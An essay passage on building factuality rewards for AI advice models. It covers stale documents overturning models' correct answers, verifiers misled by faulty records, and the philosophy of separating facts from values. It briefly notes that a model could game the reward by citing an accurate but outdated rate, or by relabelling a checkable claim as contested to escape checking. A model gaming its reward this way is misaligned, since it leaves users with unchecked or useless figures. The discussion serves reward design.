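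Language models often follow outdated documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance or rules had changed. They took questions that models answered correctly without any documents and added one outdated document. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even without an instruction to follow the document. With such an instruction, GPT-5.5 no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly.

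For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, which had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt included the date the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A verifier should therefore receive the period in which a document applies, not just its publication date. These experiments tested models that answer questions, not verifiers, but verifiers are usually the same kind of model reading the same kind of document.

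An incomplete list of replacements can be worse than no list. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards. In 24 answers, the cited standard had been replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, either alone or with a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

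| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone | Errors caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models again caught most of what they had missed, but false alarms about standards still in force also returned. The test is small and covers one collection of documents. Still, a developer who stores mortgage rates or guidelines to avoid repeated searches could create the same problem by failing to update them.

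Strict date filters can also remove useful evidence. The tool environment for *OpenFC* (2026) removes pages published after a cutoff and pages without a clear date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), only 45% of the training claims had any evidence left under a similar rule. For a claim about the current mortgage rate, such a filter could discard a lender's live but undated page, which may be the best source.

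Time-sensitive claims are easier to check when they include a date. "On 7 October 2026, lenders charged about 5% for a new five-year fixed mortgage" stays true if rates change the next day. But a model could exploit this by giving a well-documented rate from 2021, which would be accurate but useless. The reward should therefore require both a correct figure and a date close enough to that of the request.

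### What can enter the factuality reward

A working rule could take the cases in this order:

1. Add the date and place to the claim. If the sources that apply then and there agree, score it as an ordinary fact.
2. If the claim gives a probability, check the frequency and reference group behind it now. Score the probability itself only from later outcomes, and only when there are many comparable forecasts.
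3. If good sources for the same date still disagree, score only the answer's account of the disagreement, preferably against a survey or review.
4. Leave any other claim out of the factuality reward, so that it counts neither for nor against the answer, and let the preference reward cover it.

A grader should check the dates of sources before treating a claim as contested, because an old figure can look like a dispute. In AmbigDocs, one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, sources give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they date from different years. If a grader treated mortgage rates from different dates as a dispute, it would reward an answer for saying that sources disagree when one of them is out of date.

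Under this rule, the reward can immediately include the 5% mortgage rate and the record of 14 periods out of 20. It can include the 70% forecast only after the outcomes are known. It excludes the statement that shares are too expensive, but can include a statement that analysts disagree about this.

| Wrong assignment | What the model may learn | Cost to the homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a dated claim as timeless | To repeat an old rate | Compares the investment with the wrong saving |
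| Marking a forecast by one outcome | To state the likelier result as certain | Underestimates the chance of a poor return |
| Treating a disputed claim as settled | To take the side with more web pages | Acts on certainty that the experts don't have |
| Treating a settled claim as disputed | To add unnecessary doubts | Ignores a sound reason to repay or invest |
| Leaving a checkable claim to preference | To use whatever figure persuades | Relies on a figure that nobody checked |

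The fourth step of the rule leaves room for a model to relabel a checkable claim as contested. If wording alone decided the category, it could avoid a check by writing "mortgage rates are a matter of debate". The developer should use dated sources to classify the underlying question before looking at how the answer phrases it.

Some claims will remain hard to classify. Leaving one unscored loses some training signal, but scoring it by the wrong test can teach the model to make the same mistake on every similar request. This is a reason to leave doubtful claims unscored. The mortgage rate should still be scored, because the advice depends on it and anyone can look it up.

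## Can advice be divided cleanly into facts and values?

Scoring the claims in an answer separately from its judgments makes sense only if the two can be separated. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives good reason to think they can, and officials and doctors have divided real decisions this way. Several philosophers and economists have argued that the division fails at particular points, and their arguments affect what a developer can expect from a split reward.

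### The case for dividing

In decision theory, an adviser lists the possible outcomes of each act and gives each outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how good it would be for the person deciding. The best act has the highest

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

Evidence informs the probabilities, and the person's wishes determine the utilities. The earlier statin rule, p × H > D, is a simple case.

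Keeping the two apart shows what a disagreement is about. Suppose three advisers consider the same patient.

| Adviser | Chance of benefit (p) | Illness compared with tablets (H / D) | p × H / D | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.5 in 100 | 40 times as bad | 1.4 | take it |
| Ben | 3.5 in 100 | 20 times as bad | 0.7 | don't |
| Cara | 1.75 in 100 | 40 times as bad | 0.7 | don't |

Ben and Cara give the same advice, but NICE's leaflet should change only Cara's mind. An answer that states the chance correctly and asks the patient about the burden could help either of them.

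Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman used this kind of division to settle a public dispute, which they described in *Science* in 1976. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) retells the case. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullet because people shot with it could too often still fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it caused much worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal study from the period, complained that emotion had replaced reason in such arguments.

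Because everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets, officials were acting as amateur ballistics experts and the experts were making policy. Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs:

1. They found out from the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. The answers came down to stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso couldn't return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
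2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each of these.
3. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
4. They combined the weights with the ratings to find the best bullet.

The resulting bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted the new bullet.

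Much of the conflict had rested on a factual mistake, the assumption that a more effective bullet must be more lethal. The ratings showed that injury and danger to bystanders both depended on how far a bullet penetrated, whereas stopping effectiveness depended on the width of the entry wound. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three aims, so anyone who cared about those aims should have preferred it, however they weighted them.

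The weights mattered only for choosing among the best candidates. Dawes notes that just eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was better on stopping effectiveness or harm without being worse on the other. He also argues that rankings are often insensitive to the exact weights. If two qualities X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank options in much the same order.

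That reassurance weakens when the aims conflict. If X and Y have equal spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the two scores is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

At r = −0.5 it is 0.5, and at r = −0.8 it is zero. Options on a frontier conflict in this way, because a gain on one aim means a loss on the other. Similarly, taking the statin is better for the heart and worse for convenience, so the choice depends on how much weight the patient gives each.

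Equal weights weren't neutral in Denver either. The ratings for injury and for bystanders rose and fell almost together, so nearly the same consideration received two-thirds of the total weight. A council that described its aims as protecting officers and protecting everyone else would have given each aim half the weight. Trust between the police and residents wasn't among the three aims. These choices were value judgments, but the procedure let the council see and change them.

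Medicine has an established version of this procedure. Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE, in which they first rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and then rate their recommendation as strong or weak. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a weak one implies that a substantial number wouldn't.

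Excellent evidence can therefore support a weak recommendation. For the statin, large blinded trials give good evidence about muscle pain, and a panel might well rate the evidence of benefit as high. But at a risk of 9%, informed patients will disagree about whether the benefit is worth taking a daily pill. An answer modeled on GRADE would tell the patient that the evidence is good and the decision is close. A verifier could compare both ratings with a published guideline, and the patient would still make the choice.

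Values still have some effect on the first rating in GRADE. The panel decides beforehand which outcomes are critical, and it lowers the certainty rating if the plausible range of effects includes the point at which its recommendation would change. Suppose the tablets plausibly help two to five people in 100. A panel that considers them worthwhile if they help at least one person in 100 can be confident, while a panel that requires at least three should lower its rating, although both have read the same trials.

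### Does accepting a claim depend on the cost of a mistake?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a claim. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

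The earlier rule for leaving out doubtful claims, p > λ / (1 + λ), gives the threshold for accepting a claim. Here λ is how many times worse it is to accept the claim wrongly than to reject it wrongly. If λ is 99 for the drug and 4 for the buckles, the thresholds are 99% and 80%.

Rudner avoided the easier arguments that scientists have biases or that choosing a research topic involves values, because opponents could answer that these things happen outside the scientific method. He argued instead from the acceptance of hypotheses, which is part of the method.

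Each time a verifier labels a claim "supported", it also decides how much evidence is enough. Using one standard for every claim is a value judgment too, and probably a bad one, because it treats a mistake about "This statin is safe with your blood-pressure tablets" as no more serious than a mistake about "The first statin went on sale in 1987."

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inoculate children. Accepting the hypothesis for both uses would serve the doctor badly, and rejecting it by the doctor's stricter standard would serve the vet badly. The scientist should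 give both of them the probability and let each decide.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report that a hypothesis has probability *p*, a scientist must accept another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and so must again decide how sure to be. Jeffrey answered on his last page that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he didn't think they would rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics had not addressed this objection, but Jeffrey had.

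A training reward can follow Jeffrey further than a textbook can. The Brier score normally compares a model's stated confidence *q* with a label of 1 or 0, and to assign that label the verifier has to accept or reject the claim. But the verifier could instead return its own probability *v*, and the penalty could be

v(1 − q)² + (1 − v)q²

This is lowest when q = v, so no step requires a threshold. The model learns to report the verifier's probability, and the patient can decide how much certainty to require. The method is only as good as the verifier's probabilities, and someone still has to judge whether those are good enough to train on. Rudner's regress therefore still applies, as a practical question about how much checking the verifier needs.

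Douglas extends Rudner's argument to the data themselves. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Someone unsure about a slide risks either missing a cancer or raising a false alarm. Too many missed cancers make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false alarms lead to expensive and unnecessary rules. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

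Researchers could attach an uncertainty to each slide and carry it through to the final result. Douglas replies that they often can't estimate that uncertainty. For example, studies of causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and nobody knows the error rate well.

Wavell thinks Rudner's point holds for medical and social uses of science but not for the pure pursuit of knowledge. *Epistemic Virtues*, a later work on inductive reasoning, denies that Rudner established his conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the original argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. These scientists have to put their findings into a form that others can use, which can require a value judgment even if they would rather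 report only probabilities.

A chatbot answering a medical question is in the adviser's position, so even the narrower versions apply to it. They leave facts and values distinct, and Douglas says explicitly that the two differ. But they imply that somebody has to choose standards of evidence, and that developers should choose them openly. A developer could require stronger evidence for claims about drug interactions than for claims about dates, and publish the reason. Rudner similarly said that objectivity in science requires being precise about which value judgments an inquiry involves.

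### Words that describe and judge at once

Facts and values can be hard to separate even within a single word. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams described concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage as "thick". Whether an act was brutal depends on what happened, but calling it brutal also normally gives people a reason to condemn or prevent it. Hilary Putnam made a similar case about "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002).

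Putnam thought that a word like "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description and a separate verdict, such as "causes great suffering" plus "and that's bad", because no neutral description covers the right cases. A surgeon may cause great suffering without being cruel, and some cruel taunts may cause little suffering. Someone who didn't understand what is wrong with cruelty would have trouble predicting which new cases the word covers.

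Advice contains many milder examples of words that mix facts and values. "Safe" covers both how often harm occurs and whether that rate is acceptable for the purpose, so a drug might be safe enough for treating cancer but far too dangerous for treating headaches. "Aggressive" treatment is intensive, but the word can also suggest that it is excessive. Even "rare" can express an opinion, since people often use it to mean that a risk isn't worth worrying about.

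Numbers can replace much of this vocabulary. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect occurs in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and a "common" one in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. By this convention, muscle pain is a common side effect of statins, with about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people in the first year, and severe muscle damage is rare, with 3 extra cases per 10,000. A verifier using the convention would reject "Statins rarely cause muscle pain", and two verifiers using it would have much less reason to disagree.

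But patients may not know the convention, and one who reads that muscle pain is "common" could expect a risk far above 1 in 100. Giving the exact figure avoids that problem, but a patient who asks "Is it safe?" can't learn from it whether someone who knows the subject would worry about such a risk. A list of percentages also covers only the harms that its author thought to include, whereas the word "safe" covers every serious harm.

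For some words, the answer depends on the measure. "Aggressive" could refer to the dose, the number of drugs or the chance of complications, and two treatment plans might rank differently on each. Other words have no useful measure. If someone asks "Is my brother neglecting our father?", the number of visits per week is relevant, but no number of visits defines neglect. The answer also depends on what the father needs, what the brother can manage and what one can fairly expect of a son.

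An answer can keep both a word like "safe" and the number behind it: "Most doctors would call this safe. About one person in 100 gets muscle pain from it." A verifier can check the number, and a rater can judge whether the word fits it. This works for "safe" and "rare" but helps little with "neglect", because a rater who hasn't already judged the brother won't know which facts the verifier should have checked.

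### Why choices don't separate beliefs from values

Some sentences mix facts with values, and raters' scores do too. Using a verifier to score the facts and raters to score the values doesn't fully separate the two, because raters choose between answers partly based on what they believe. Economists have shown that it is impossible to tell from choices alone how much is due to beliefs and how much to values.

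Suppose a bet pays x₁ in one possible state of the world and x₂ in another. A person with probabilities π₁ and π₂ values it at

π₁ · u₁(x₁) + π₂ · u₂(x₂)

where u₁ and u₂ give the value of money in each state. Now double π₁ and halve u₁. The first product doesn't change, so neither does any choice between bets. The two probabilities no longer add up to 1, but dividing both by their sum fixes that without changing the ranking of the bets. The same choices therefore fit many combinations of beliefs and values.

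*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a wife who values an extra dollar more if her husband is healthy than if he is paralysed. Suppose she values it twice as much if he is healthy, yet is indifferent between a dollar paid if he is healthy and a dollar paid if he is paralysed. She must then think he is half as likely to be healthy as paralysed, which gives him a one-in-three chance of being healthy. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will wrongly conclude that she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

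The usual solution, which goes back to Leonard Savage in 1954, is to assume that the value of money or any other prize doesn't depend on the state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) explains that ordinary choices can't reveal whether this assumption is true. It does no harm if the aim is only to predict the wife's choices, but it is hard to defend as a way to learn what she believes unless she clearly has no stake in which state occurs. People who ask for medical advice nearly always have such a stake.

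*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) shows that it can help to add information about the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Its theory requires the person's actual preferences to be consistent with these, and derives beliefs and values together from both. However, *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, so the theory doesn't guarantee a single answer about what the person believes. A related set of axioms does guarantee a single answer.

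The same algebra applies to a reward model that learns from raters' preferences. One group of raters might, like Ana, believe that the statin helps 3.5 people in 100 and consider the illness 40 times as bad as the tablets. A second group might wrongly believe that it helps seven in 100 but consider the illness only 20 times as bad. The product is 1.4 for both groups, so they prefer "take it" equally often and equally strongly, and the reward model learns the same thing from each.

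Now the developer adds a factuality reward, and the model learns to write "three or four in 100". The advice still follows for the first group but not for the second, because the correct figure lowers their product to 0.7 and they should now prefer "don't take it". But the reward model still gives a higher score to the recommendation that depended on the wrong figure. The model's answer would contain a correct statistic and advice based on an incorrect one, and neither score would reveal the conflict. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two groups would still agree.

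Hypothetical questions could separate raters' values from their factual beliefs. The developer could ask raters which advice they would prefer if the statin helped two people in 100, or three, or six. The first group should switch to "take it" above 2.5 in 100 and the second above five. The developer could then combine each group's values with the verified figure. But raters would have to set aside what they believe about statins, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had trouble judging different qualities separately.

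Assumptions about how people choose can also help separate their values from their beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who have the same goal but choose differently between short stretches of behaviour because they hold different beliefs about their environment. It assumes that each person adds the reward within a stretch to their own estimate of the reward that will follow, and it recovers the same reward function from both, even when their beliefs are wrong. The result is encouraging, but the researchers know how the simulated people choose. Nobody has an equally exact account of why a rater prefers one page of medical advice to another.

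### Misleading with true sentences

Advice can also imply a judgment it never states, even when every claim in it is precise, true and free of value words. In the philosopher Paul Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The letter mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. Both statements are true, but any reader will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy.

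Selecting different statistics from the same set can produce opposite answers about the statin. Every sentence in the table is correct, given NICE's figures and an initial risk of 9%.

| Encouraging answer | Discouraging answer |
|---|---|
| Without a statin, about 9 in 100 people at your risk get heart disease or a stroke within ten years. | Without a statin, about 91 in 100 people at your risk get neither within ten years. |
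| A statin prevents more than a third of these cases. | For 96 or 97 people in 100, the tablets make no difference to either. |
| Severe muscle damage affects about 3 extra people in 10,000. | About 28 in 100 people who take a statin get muscle pain. |

Suppose each sentence yields one claim. Both answers then have three claims, all supported, so any reward calculated from the verdicts on single claims must score them equally. A better verifier wouldn't help, and neither would removing one sentence, because the other two would still lean the same way. The slant comes from the combination of facts in the answer and the facts left out, so it isn't in any single claim.

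Choosing examples has the same effect. In the earlier mortgage question, shares returned more than 5% a year in 14 of 20 past periods. An answer could accurately describe six of the good periods and mention none of the bad ones. A homeowner who took those six as typical would think that investing was almost certain to pay off.

The order in which events are mentioned can also affect meaning. "He stopped his statin and had a heart attack" suggests that stopping the statin caused the heart attack, and swapping the two clauses removes that suggestion. An extractor that splits each version into its two events will produce the same pair of claims, and if both events happened, the verifier will pass them regardless of which came first.

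A checklist that included the number of people who benefit would penalise both answers in the table, but the right list depends on the reader. A concert pianist might care more about weakness in the hands than about a small change in the risk of a stroke. For common questions, a panel of doctors and patients could write a reasonable list in advance that covers the facts most people care about, though it would miss some that matter a great deal to a few.

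Testing what readers come to believe, as Band and colleagues did, would catch some of what a list misses. For example, it would show whether many readers of the encouraging answer took "more than a third" to mean a third of everyone. It wouldn't show whether an answer spent too long on muscle pain, because there is no correct amount of emphasis to compare it with.

### Which requests split well?

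The objections apply with very different force to different requests.

| Request | How well it splits | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two five-year mortgages will cost me less? | Very well | There is one aim, and arithmetic settles it. |
| Should I take a statin at a risk of 9%? | Fairly well | Good figures exist, and the patient can say how much they mind tablets. |
| Should I repay my mortgage or invest? | Partly | Experts disagree about the main probability. |
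| Should my father stop dialysis? | Poorly | He may value life on dialysis differently once he has lived with it for longer. |
| Is my brother neglecting our father? | Very poorly | The judgment determines which facts are relevant. |

A developer can often tell in advance whether a recommendation depends on the listed facts by asking what new figure would reverse it. Ana, for example, would advise against the statin if it helped fewer than 2.5 people in 100. An adviser who can't imagine any finding that would change the advice is relying on something other than the listed facts. That isn't necessarily a fault, but checking those facts more carefully won't improve the advice.

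Another test is to have two people who disagree about the advice list the relevant facts separately. Two doctors who disagreed about the statin would probably produce similar lists, but the brother and his sister might not. If each left out what the other put first, their values would already have determined which facts an extractor received.

The wording of the request is also a clue to how much of the answer a verifier can check. It can check much of it if a developer can replace the evaluative words with measurements and the person still recognises their question. "Is it safe?" can mostly be rephrased as a question about the chances of particular harms, but "Is he neglecting him?" can't be reduced to a question about visits.

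Values matter least when one option is better on every aim, as the new bullet in Denver was when compared with the old one. The developer then needs correct ratings and a complete list of aims, but not the person's weights. When each option is better on some aim, small differences in the weights can reverse the advice, so the model needs to ask about them before it recommends anything.

For a request like the one about the brother, a high factuality score is weak evidence of a good answer. The verifier might confirm that he visits twice a week, lives 40 miles away and missed their father's last hospital appointment. A fair answer and a vindictive one could both include all three facts. To tell them apart, a rater has to read the whole answer and know something about the family, and may need to hear from the brother.
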